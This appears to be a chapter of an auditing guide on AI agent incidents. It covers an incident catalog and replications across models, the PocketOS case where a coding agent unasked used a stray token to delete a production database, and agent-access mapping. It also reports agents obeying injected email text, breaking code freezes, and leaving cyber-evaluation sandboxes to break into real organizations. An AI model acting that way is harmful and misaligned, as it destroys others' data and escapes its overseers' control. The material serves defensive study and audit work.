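Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and could not confirm seven. Two records conflicted with their sources. In one, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

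They then kept the 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own choice of action caused the harm and which they could rebuild without training a model:

| Kind of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Real-world harm | 72 |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product | 89 |
| Events in AI developers' own evaluations | 28 |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 |

An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, but in only 10 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Security researchers look for attacks, so a firm that learns about agents mainly from their work will get a misleading picture of what has gone wrong in practice. The most common real-world harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents.

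AI models labeled the root causes in the catalog based on summaries of the reports. If a report listed several causes, the models chose the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, a deletion in the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the task was unclear. This rule emphasizes the agent's part in each incident, so the labels can't show whether the agent or the firm was more to blame. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When another model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same root cause for 55.

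### How much depends on the model

The researchers built 108 replications from 96 of the incidents and ran five models on them, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs.

This is the strongest evidence for starting with the firm's systems, because removing the hazard reduced harm far more than replacing the worst of the five models with the best. But the rate in the controls was low partly because they were designed so that even a reckless actor could not cause the harm in question. The result confirms that the harm depended on the hazard, not that an agent is safe once a firm has fixed one weakness.

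Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in harm rates, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, went with each factor. Differences between replications explained 75% of it, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. The last figure may suggest that the choice of model hardly matters, but that would be a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models cause harm like this:

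| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% of runs | 80% of runs |
| System 2 | 10% of runs | 0% of runs |

The systems differ by 80 percentage points and the models by 10, so the systems explain about 98% of the variance and the models about 2%. Yet a firm that runs System 2 can remove all the harm by choosing Model B. In the real results, the best model caused just over half as much harm as the worst.

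The 2% also depends on which models the researchers compared. All five were current, and adding much older ones would probably have raised it. The 75% partly reflects differences between the replications in their tasks and in whether an attacker is present, so it can't all be attributed to firms' systems. The researchers also replayed 208 harmful runs, changing one thing at a time. In 63 of them, the harm fell by at least half when the researchers removed the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to finish. The instructions that staff write for an agent therefore belong in the audit too.

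How much the model matters depends on the kind of mistake. The table shows the lowest and highest harm rates among the five models for some of the root causes in Wang and colleagues' study.

| Root cause | Example | Replications | Harm rate across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent deletes files in the wrong place | 10 | 17% to 21% |
| Unchecked authority | It publishes internal screenshots without approval | 19 | 29% to 44% |
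| Untrusted component | It installs a malicious add-on at the user's request | 13 | 49% to 73% |
| Instruction disregard | It breaks a code freeze | 8 | 0% to 30% |
| Untrusted instruction | It obeys text that an attacker put in an email | 43 | 0% to 28% |

The choice of model made almost no difference for wrong targets, so a firm has to rely on its own systems there. Even the best model caused harm in about half of the runs with malicious add-ons, so somebody should check add-ons before an agent can install them.

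The model mattered much more when outsiders' text reached the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 such runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 28%. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers should put more effort into comparing models than one whose agent works only on internal files. Instruction disregard also differed widely between models, but those figures come from only eight replications.

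### Evidence that better models help

On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, caused harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It avoided the harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had caused it. The comparison leaves out 45 replications, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. The new model's 95% confidence interval is 9% to 18%, so it is clearly better than the worst earlier model but may not be better than the best, which caused harm in 15% of runs.

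The researchers also tested two coding agents as their vendors sell them, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran without approval prompts on ten replications of destructive actions. Neither product caused any harm in 27 runs across nine of the ten replications. In the Replit replication, both stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze.

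The remaining replication was modeled on an incident with Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Both products destroyed files in every run. Apple's iCloud can move files online and leave empty placeholders on the computer. An agent that copies the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the original folder loses the files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided this mistake, so a newer model can help even where an earlier one failed in every run.

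The good results seem to come more from the models than from the products around them, because the same models did about as well in the researchers' own simple setup. In that setup, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 4 of the 10 replications. For coding work, a firm has some reason to prefer GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Sonnet 4.6. But each product ran each replication only three times. By the formula Wang and colleagues use for upper bounds, a model that does no harm in three runs could still have a true harm rate as high as 56%. After 30 harmless runs, the bound falls to 11%.

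Results from older and weaker models also suggest that the model matters. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five current models repeated the harm. Older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of those same, unchanged replications. In one original incident, an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The current models avoided this mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated it. A firm that runs such a model to save money may face harm rates above the 18% to 33% in the main results.

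Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their replications. This figure includes the 23 cases that needed an older or weaker model and 16 others that worked only in later rounds of testing, most of them after the researchers adjusted the replication. It does not mean that current models repeat 89% of reported incidents.

### From simulated harm to a firm's own risk

Every replication puts a hazard where ordinary work will meet it. The 18% to 33% are therefore rates per encounter with a hazard, and the rate per task in a real firm depends on how often its agents meet one. Suppose that one task in 200 does so (an invented figure) and that the agent then causes harm a quarter of the time. The rate is

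1/200 × 1/4 = 1/800

or about one harmful task in 800. If one task in 10 meets a hazard, it is one in 40. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often real work meets a hazard, and the answer probably differs greatly from firm to firm.

The simulations may understate or overstate the risk of harm. They allow an agent at most 10 to 26 turns, while real agents can work for hours and so have more chances to go wrong. But a real workplace may also have checks that the press reports did not mention. To test how much the results depended on the builder, the researchers had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing replications. The two sets had similar overall harm rates (11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33), but they agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

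Public reports also distort the mix of incidents, since people are more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Victims may never notice that an attacker has misused an agent, so the true share of harm that involved no attacker could be lower than 62 in 72.

A firm also can't choose a vendor by counting reports. The catalog links 53 incidents to Anthropic's products, 50 to OpenAI's and 22 to Google's. Wang and colleagues think these numbers follow the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include events in their own evaluations. Wider use of agents may also partly explain the rise in incidents without an attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

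### Other counts of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, each with a supporting quotation from its source. Of the 184 records with real harm, 87 (47%) were safety failures that no attacker had set off, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' catalog. Much of the difference probably comes from scope, since the registry also includes attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. The share of harm without an attacker depends heavily on which events a catalog includes, but in both catalogs it is too large for an auditor to ignore.

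Percentages from such a registry depend on where the records come from, so they shouldn't be read as risks. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% if one leaves out the ten websites that supplied the most records. Real harm also appears in 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for systems that need a person's approval. This gap is weak evidence for approvals because nearly all the records of approval-based systems come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone. Kumar and colleagues warn that their data can't show an effect of autonomy.

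Cyera, a data security company, published another count. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) searched 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev used an AI model to clean and group the reports before a manual review, and they acknowledge that their data lean toward dramatic public incidents.

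The paper's figures should also be read with care. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. The paper attributes the AWS interruption to the agent without mentioning Amazon's denial. It also concludes, without testing this, that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the cases.

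Even so, data loss makes up a large part of the reported damage in both Cyera's count and Wang and colleagues' catalog. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two were independent, but such catalogs draw on many of the same news stories and incident databases, so a single widely reported deletion can appear in all of them.

Security companies also sponsor surveys that ask firms whether an agent has caused an incident. These surveys deserve more caution than the CyberArk survey on privileged access. A security manager can check whether access is always on, but "incident" can mean anything from a blocked request to a lost database. The surveys also count a firm with one agent the same as a firm with a thousand, and their sponsors usually sell protection against the problem. Before using a figure from one of them, an auditor should read the exact question and find out who answered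 it and how many agents their firms ran.

None of these catalogs or surveys gives a rate of harm per deployment. To calculate one, researchers would need to count all incidents, including unreported ones, and the agents in use or tasks completed. To judge whether an agent is riskier than an employee, they would also need the same figures for people doing the same work. A firm can start collecting this data by recording how many tasks its agents complete and how many go wrong.

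### Dividing the effort

An auditor can compare the two kinds of effort even without knowing the firm's overall risk. Let f be the share of hazards that the audit finds and removes, and let r be the harm that a better model causes as a fraction of the harm from the firm's present one. Then

share of harm remaining = (1 − f) × r

The best and worst of the five models in Wang and colleagues' study give r = 18/33, or about 0.55. Suppose the audit removes 60% of the hazards, an invented figure. The audit alone then leaves 40% of the harm, the better model alone leaves 55%, and the two together leave 22%. At this value of r, the audit reduces harm more than changing the model does if it removes over 45% of the hazards.

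The formula assumes that all hazards are equally common and harmful, that each repair works completely, and that the better model helps equally with every hazard. The last assumption is false for wrong targets, where a better model would barely help. But a better model may avoid hazards that the audit missed. If the firm already uses one of the better models, r is close to 1 and most of the possible improvement is in the firm's systems.

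Separate databases protect the firm whichever model it uses, until somebody reconnects them. But a comparison of models goes out of date when the vendor releases a new version, so the firm has to repeat it. Replications like Wang and colleagues' can serve as the test.

A firm can reasonably compare two or three models briefly on its own tasks, rule out any that do clearly worse, and spend the rest of the audit on its systems. The comparison should take longer if the agent will read text from outsiders, and it should include many runs, because a model that behaves well three times may misbehave on the fourth.

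## Mapping what the agent can reach

Before a firm can repair the systems an agent might damage, it has to know which ones the agent can affect. The agent's settings show only some of them, because its access also depends on the account it runs under, the files that account can read, and the systems that accept the credentials in those files. An auditor can map these connections, starting at the agent and following each one until it leads to an outcome the firm would not want.

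### The mapping procedure

The auditor works outward from the agent:

1. List the agents. Include coding assistants on developers' laptops, agents that run on a schedule, agents built into products the firm already buys, and any sub-agents these can start.
2. Write down the identity each agent runs under. It may be an employee's account, an account that several programs share, or one that belongs to the agent alone.
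3. List the credentials that this identity can read from where the agent runs. Look for keys in configuration files, passwords in a program's settings and sign-ins saved in a browser, whether or not anyone meant the agent to use them.
4. List the connected tools, such as plugins and links to mail or databases, and what each one can change.
5. Find out which systems each credential opens and what it allows there.
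6. Follow the chains. For each system the agent can reach, ask what it holds or controls that opens another. Stop when the chain arrives at a consequential effect or at a control that reliably blocks it.

Consequential effects include deleting or publishing data, paying money, granting access and releasing software. It helps to list them by result. *AuthorityLens* (2026) compares agent systems by 599 outcomes, each defined by what happens to something protected, regardless of which tool causes it. A map organized this way includes "delete the customer database" even if no tool has that name.

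Many firms connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, warns that a tool's access grows as its makers add features, and that nobody reduces it when they retire a feature. The auditor should therefore record each tool's current access, which may exceed what somebody approved when installing it.

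A credential's label shows only its intended use, so finding out what it opens requires a test. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway, a cloud company that hosts its customers' software. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker stole a credential intended only for building that software. The attacker's first attempts to use it elsewhere failed, but an internal task scheduler accepted it as a trusted client and gave access to records of other customers' builds. A map based on the credential's purpose would have missed this path. An auditor can look for such paths by trying each credential on each system with a harmless request, such as one for a list of names, and noting which requests succeed.

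A map of what an agent can reach is never fully complete, because agents can discover tools and other agents while they run. For this reason, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that nobody can fix the system's boundary at design time. A firm can make its map more dependable by blocking every network connection the agent's work doesn't need, because this also cuts the agent off from many systems missing from the map. The firm should also update the map whenever a tool, credential or account changes.

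### Why a list of permissions understates effective authority

A permission lets an actor perform a specific operation on a specific object. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* contrasts permission with authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although it doesn't appear in any list of his permissions.

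The difference matters most when another system acts on what the agent writes. Suppose an agent's permissions list contains only the right to edit a firm's code, not to access production. If an automatic job installs the latest code on the live servers every night and can change the live database, the agent can delete live data by editing a file.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send email can email those records to a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking whether any two permitted tools would together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits the combination. It judges that there is no satisfactory answer for most current deployments. Checking every pair is slow because n tools form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 tools. A quicker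 way is to mark the tools that read private data and those that send data out, and look for agents that have both kinds.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that steps within a single task need separate permissions, such as reading a document, passing it to an outside service and sharing a draft with another agent. A map of the agent's access should therefore show these steps as separate connections, so that the firm can allow one without the others.

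A map can also overstate what an agent can do, since a program in the middle of a chain may block a request. Miller and Shapiro note that the arrangement of permissions alone can reliably rule out an effect but can't confirm one. If a complete map shows no path from the agent to the payroll system, the agent cannot affect payroll, but if there is a path, the auditor still has to test the systems along it.

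### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which Railway hosted.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system where developers try changes first. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token to make the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions. Within nine seconds, the agent had deleted the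 volume, which held PocketOS's live data.

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts include the same request, and in both the token was stored on the user's machine and the API carried out the deletion immediately. These points are well supported because the companies had opposing interests. Crane blamed Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was defending its product.

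Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, the widest level available. But he conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

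Each is partly right. *Public API*, part of Railway's developer documentation, describes tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment such as staging. These options limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A reply in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a later thread on the company's forum, confirms that Railway has no read-only tokens. If the domains belonged to live services, as seems likely, even a token limited to managing those services could probably have deleted their data.

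Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but deletions through the API skipped this delay. A forum thread from earlier that month shows that Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on April 13, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". antjanlaban described the deletion as a personal mistake, so people as well as agents could lose data this way.

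The companies also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion also removed the backups from view, making them "look unavailable", and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. PocketOS could not restore its recent backups without Railway's help, so it went back to the three-month-old copy. Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

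Railway had recovered the data by April 27, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days and that many readers blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file was PocketOS's own weakness, though it would have mattered less if the token had granted less access.

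Railway then changed its API so that volumes deleted through it now stay recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab said the company also delays deleting the backups and would review how customers choose a token. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so customers need another copy elsewhere.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can access. This is an improvement, but he overstates it when he claims that an agent using the server cannot "go rogue." The PocketOS agent caused its damage by bypassing the interfaces Railway had designed for safety, and an agent connected to the new server could do the same if it found an old token on disk.

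When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, although Crane and much of the press called it a confession. A model's explanation of an earlier action may not match what produced the action, and the same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. One of the rules the agent quoted is about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and doesn't mention storage volumes. The request and the token's access are much better evidence, and an auditor could have checked both beforehand.

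### The deletion as a graph

In a graph of the case, each line leads from something the agent controls to something it can control next:

```
Agent working in staging
  └─ file on the user's machine
       └─ token for managing domains
            └─ Railway's API
                 ├─ delete the volume ─────────> live data and backups
                 ├─ delete the whole project ──> live data
                 └─ reset the database password,
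                    log in and delete rows ────> live data
```

The agent took the route through the volume. The other two routes are inferences from Railway's documentation, which states that an account token can do anything its owner can and gives examples of deleting projects and resetting database passwords. The password route would also require the database to accept outside connections. A full map might include more routes, such as a browser already signed in to Railway.

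All three routes to the live data require the token, so storing it where the agent could not read it would have blocked them all. The table compares this with other changes.

| Change | Routes it closes | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Store the token out of the agent's reach | All three | Somebody has to fetch it for each domain change |
| Use a token limited to staging | All three | It can't manage the live service's domains |
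| Use a token limited to production | Deletion of the whole project, at most | The firm needs a token for each environment |
| Have a person confirm each deletion | Deleting the volume or the project | Automated clean-up jobs stop and wait |
| Delay volume deletion by 48 hours | None, but the firm can recover the volume | Unwanted volumes take up space for two days |

A token limited to staging would protect the live data equally well, but it could not do the job Crane created the original token for. Someone would need a second token for the live domains, and if they saved it in another file the agent could read, the agent could reach the live data again.

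The drawbacks in the last row are minor. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted toward the storage limit. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another customer, alfer-svg (2026), tried six ways to remove a volume, and all of them appeared to fail. One had worked, but the volume was still in its 48-hour grace period. Neither customer could shorten the delay. For most firms, being able to recover a deleted database is worth this inconvenience.

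On a larger map, several connections may have to go. The problem is then to choose a set of connections to remove so that no path is left from the agent to the live data and

total cost = sum of the costs of the removed connections

is as low as possible. Suppose that PocketOS changes its domains four times a month and that fetching the token takes five minutes. Keeping the token out of reach then costs 20 minutes a month. If 30 clean-up jobs a month each wait 10 minutes for a person's confirmation, that change costs 300 minutes and still leaves the password route open. (All these figures are invented.)

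In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used this method to map the computers, accounts and user groups of an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. They wanted to stop an attacker who controlled one computer from using the accounts signed in there to take over others. Their program proposed connections to remove, and an administrator accepted or rejected each proposal. The program learned from these answers which changes would disrupt people's work, and adjusted its later proposals to match. After a few hours of the administrator's time, the number of machines from which such an attack could spread widely had fallen by 96%.

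The result comes from a single organization and concerns attackers, but the same kinds of unneeded connections turn up on maps of what agents can reach. They include access people kept after changing jobs, access given to a large group for one event, and powerful accounts that sign in to ordinary machines. A small firm doesn't need the software, because it can draw its map by hand and ask the people affected what they would lose if each connection were removed.

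### Six patterns to check for

Some weaknesses recur on such maps. Salomon and colleagues describe six of them as types of "agentic posture vulnerability", a lasting combination of tools, credentials and settings that lets an ordinary task cause a consequential effect that exceeds the agent's mandate, skips a required check, or leaves too little evidence to reconstruct what happened. The mandate is what the firm has authorized the agent to do in its instructions, tickets and policies.

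The checks in this table adapt the ones Salomon and colleagues propose.

| Pattern | What it looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent acts without approval where mistakes are costly | Attempt a high-impact action on a copy and confirm that something blocks it or asks for approval |
| Unreviewed installed capability | Somebody added a plugin or MCP server without a review | Compare the installed tools with the approved list, and confirm that removed ones no longer run |
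| Over-broad connector authority | A tool can change or delete records when the task only needs to read them | Send a request outside the task and confirm that the system refuses it |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read keys that are broader or last longer than the task requires | List the reach and expiry date of every readable key, and confirm that revoked keys stop working |
| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can act through a service that doesn't record who did what | Take a harmless action by each route and find it in the logs |
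| Collapsed environment boundaries | A development session can reach production | Attempt a harmless change to production from development and confirm that it fails or needs a separate step |

The patterns overlap. The PocketOS token is a case of unmediated credential access, and because it worked in production, it also collapsed the boundary between staging and production. Salomon and colleagues drew the list from their field observations and existing guidance, and they have no figures on how common each pattern is. They work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. The list is still useful because a firm can do most of these checks with tools it already has.

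For each effect on the map, the auditor can ask whether the mandate supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unclear. Salomon and colleagues recommend having a person review unclear cases instead of automatically treating them as violations. For example, an agent that tidies old test files may well need to delete some, and its instructions may not have mentioned deletion. Whatever remains after this review goes into the firm's record of open weaknesses.

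### Choosing the agent's identity

The easiest choice is to let an agent inherit an employee's permissions, which avoids setting up more credentials. Railway (2026) says its own command-line agent "can do anything you can do and nothing more". But that limit gives little protection when the employee can delete the production database, and the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent acted.

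Miller and Shapiro explain why programs so often end up with all of a user's access. The Unix command `cp` receives the names of the files to copy as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. The command `cat` can make the same copy using only two files that the user has already opened for it. An agent that has to find the right file itself is like `cp`, so the firm can limit its access only by deciding in advance where it may look.

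A separate identity makes this easier because the firm can grant the agent's account fewer permissions than any employee has and can recognize its actions in the logs. *Overlaying Governance* recommends that agents never impersonate users and act only on permissions that somebody has delegated to them. Some systems also cap what a person can delegate. When an outside application connects to Railway on a user's behalf, it gets no more access than it requests and no more than the user has. If it requests administrator rights for an ordinary member, it gets a member's rights.

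Giving an agent or sub-agent its own identity helps only if its account can't read the files where staff keep their credentials. A separate identity alone would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent picked up a token that a person had created. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that a reviewer be able to read exactly what authority a sub-agent received and check that it is narrower than its parent's.

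Short-lived credentials reduce the risk further, because a forgotten one soon stops working. Dunagan and colleagues describe an early version for maintenance scripts, which often signed in to many machines with one powerful account. Their script instead creates a temporary administrator account on each machine, does its work there and deletes the account. Changing an existing script to work this way took fewer than 20 lines of code. If PocketOS's domain token had expired when the domain work was done, the agent probably could not have used it.

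Multiplying the number of systems a credential opens by the hours it remains valid gives a rough comparison of the three choices. The figures below are invented and cover a 720-hour month.

| Identity | Calculation | System-hours of access |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited staff permissions | 40 systems × 720 hours | 28,800 |
| Separate agent identity | 5 systems × 720 hours | 3,600 |
| Credentials issued per task | 100 tasks × 2 systems × ½ hour | 100 |

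The product measures how much access is available for something other than the current task, but not mistakes within the task. An agent with a valid half-hour credential for the right database can still delete the wrong table, so production work needs other limits too. The firm should also check that stopping a task cancels requests already sent, because they may do damage before the credential expires.

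Issuing credentials per task takes the most work to run. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that general-purpose agents do such varied work that firms end up choosing between too much access and frequent interruptions. A reasonable compromise is to give every agent its own identity with standing access to low-risk systems, and to issue short-lived credentials for production. Letting an agent inherit an employee's permissions is acceptable where the employee's account can't cause serious harm.

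### Permissions that nobody uses

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also collects figures on unused access, including one vendor's finding that identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Companies that publish such analyses usually sell tools for removing excess access, as CyberArk does. The figure also depends on how the vendor counts permissions, since a single administrator role can include thousands of operations that its holder never needs.

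It also reports that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that test and release software, had more access than they needed. That figure counts a workflow with one unnecessary permission the same as one with fifty. The evidence on agents' own tools is less exact. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that MCP applications frequently run with excessive privileges, often without the user's knowledge, but it also argues that suitable limits are hard to set in advance for such general-purpose software.

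Excess permissions persist largely because the people who hold them never use them, so nothing goes wrong. Agents may be more likely to use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models chose such tools more often after a temporary failure. The PocketOS agent likewise used the domain token after a credential problem, though a single incident can't show that the problem caused the choice.

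Staff may need a permission they rarely use, such as for closing the yearly accounts or handling an emergency. Dunagan and colleagues observed sign-ins over a brief period, such as a week, and then restored access only to the accounts that had used it. A permission used once every 90 days has only about an 8% chance (7/90) of appearing in a week's log. The auditor should therefore ask the permission's owner before removing staff access, and keep a quick way to restore it. A new agent has no existing duties to disrupt, so its account can start with no permissions and gain them as its tasks require.

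## Finding data, passwords and services left open

Some of the paths on such a map have stayed harmless only because nobody looked for them. A salary file that every employee can open does little damage while no one knows where it is, and a password in public code does none until somebody reads it. The auditor's next step is to find these openings, both those that staff can reach and those that outsiders can reach.

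### How a workplace assistant brings up old files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their firm's files and mail. Microsoft says it shows users only data they have permission to view. But people often have permission to view far more than anyone intended, which Microsoft calls oversharing.

An invented example shows how an old mistake comes to light:

1. In 2019, a manager saves a spreadsheet of planned salaries in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files. Three colleagues need it. To save time, the manager shares it with a ready-made group called "everyone except external users".
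2. The manager leaves the firm, but the permission stays.
3. For years nobody else opens the spreadsheet, because they would have to guess that it exists and search for it.
4. The firm turns on Copilot. An analyst preparing for a pay review asks what analysts at the firm usually earn.
5. Copilot searches everything the analyst may open, finds the spreadsheet and puts its figures in the answer.

The analyst broke no rule, but an ordinary question exposed the weakness left by the 2019 permission. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that people used to need to know what to search for, but now a routine work question can bring up an overshared site. Microsoft, advising customers from its own experience with Copilot, writes that "security through obscurity doesn't cut it".

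An agent running under the analyst's account could also email the figures to a client.

Microsoft lists the "everyone except external users" group among the common causes of oversharing. Another is the lack of sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential and let the system enforce rules about who may use it. Microsoft says that customers of all sizes recognize these problems and that many have "years of content governance debt". These claims come from conversations with customers, so they don't show how common the problems are.

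### Checking what staff can find

Microsoft's guidance has three phases: an optional pilot, deployment and operation. Microsoft's *Episode 1* allows two to four days for the pilot, in which a few users with access to low-risk content try Copilot. Administrators export a list of the 100 most visited sites and assess them for oversharing. This is a sensible start because a mistake on a busy site affects the most people. The auditor also has to look beyond this list, since ranking by visits puts forgotten sites last, and those are protected only because few people know about them.

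The most direct check is to search as an ordinary employee rather than as an administrator, whose account may open files that staff can't. The auditor can use the access of a new starter and of a contractor to ask both everyday questions and pointed ones about passwords, disciplinary letters or planned layoffs. For each file that should not have appeared, the auditor records its owner and the permission that exposed it. It helps to start by sharing a harmless file containing an odd phrase with the whole company. If a search for the phrase doesn't find that file, an empty result for "salaries" isn't evidence that salary files are restricted.

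A clean result has the same limit as a few harmless test runs of a model. If n questions drawn at random from those staff really ask expose nothing, the true share of questions that expose something could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

This is 6% for 60 questions and 1.3% for 300. If a firm's staff ask 2,000 questions a day, 1.3% would still mean about 25 exposures a day. Pointed questions find more problems, but the formula doesn't apply to them because they aren't a random sample.

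The auditor should also list everything that the whole company can open, whether through a group or a link that works for any employee. Microsoft's administration tools produce such lists, but according to the consultancy EPC Group, the report on the "everyone except external users" group returns only the top 100 sites, and the activity reports cover only the last 28 days. A link created in 2019 and unused since may be missing from both, so a large firm will need a script that goes through every site.

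Administrators can hide a site from Copilot without changing who can open it. This is quick to set up, but EPC Group warns that on sites with over 500,000 items the change can take more than a week to reach Copilot. Syskit, which sells software for managing permissions, calls such tools a "band-aid" and argues that nothing replaces correct permissions. Despite its commercial interest, Syskit is right, because an agent that opens files by another route would still find the hidden site.

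Sites without an owner need separate treatment. Some broad access is still necessary, such as access to the holiday calendar, so somebody has to decide which sites need it, but a review that emails each owner gets no reply from people who have left. The auditor can find sites without an owner by comparing the list of site owners with the current staff list. For each one, the firm either appoints an owner or restricts the site to a few people and waits to see who asks for access again.

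Credentials in code and documents, often called secrets, are the most urgent to find because they give access to other systems. Scanning programs look for text that matches a known key format or is too random to be ordinary words. They can easily miss a sentence such as "the booking system login is Summer2024", so the auditor should also search documents, chats and support tickets for words like "password" and "login". In code, the scan must also cover earlier versions, because deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the history.

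Deleting a credential from a file does not disable copies that somebody may already have made. The firm should find out what the credential gives access to, issue a replacement to any program that needs one, revoke the old credential and confirm that it no longer works. A scan of developers' machines might have found the PocketOS token.

Even a leading AI developer can have many secrets that an agent can read. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's own agents could read 956 secrets stored inside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

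### What was wrong at the organizations that agents entered

In 2026, some agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of real organizations that had not agreed to a test. The agents had instructions to break into fictional targets, so these cases are poor evidence of how an office agent behaves, but better evidence of how secure the organizations were.

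The weaknesses in the Google cases were the simplest. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the incidents at the three developers, relying on Reuters and the Guardian for Google's. In May 2026, Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three organizations. It guessed a password at one and used credentials it had found in public code repositories at the other two. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases. The company reportedly did not disclose them at first because it judged that the organizations had suffered no damage, so there may be similar cases that outsiders don't know about.

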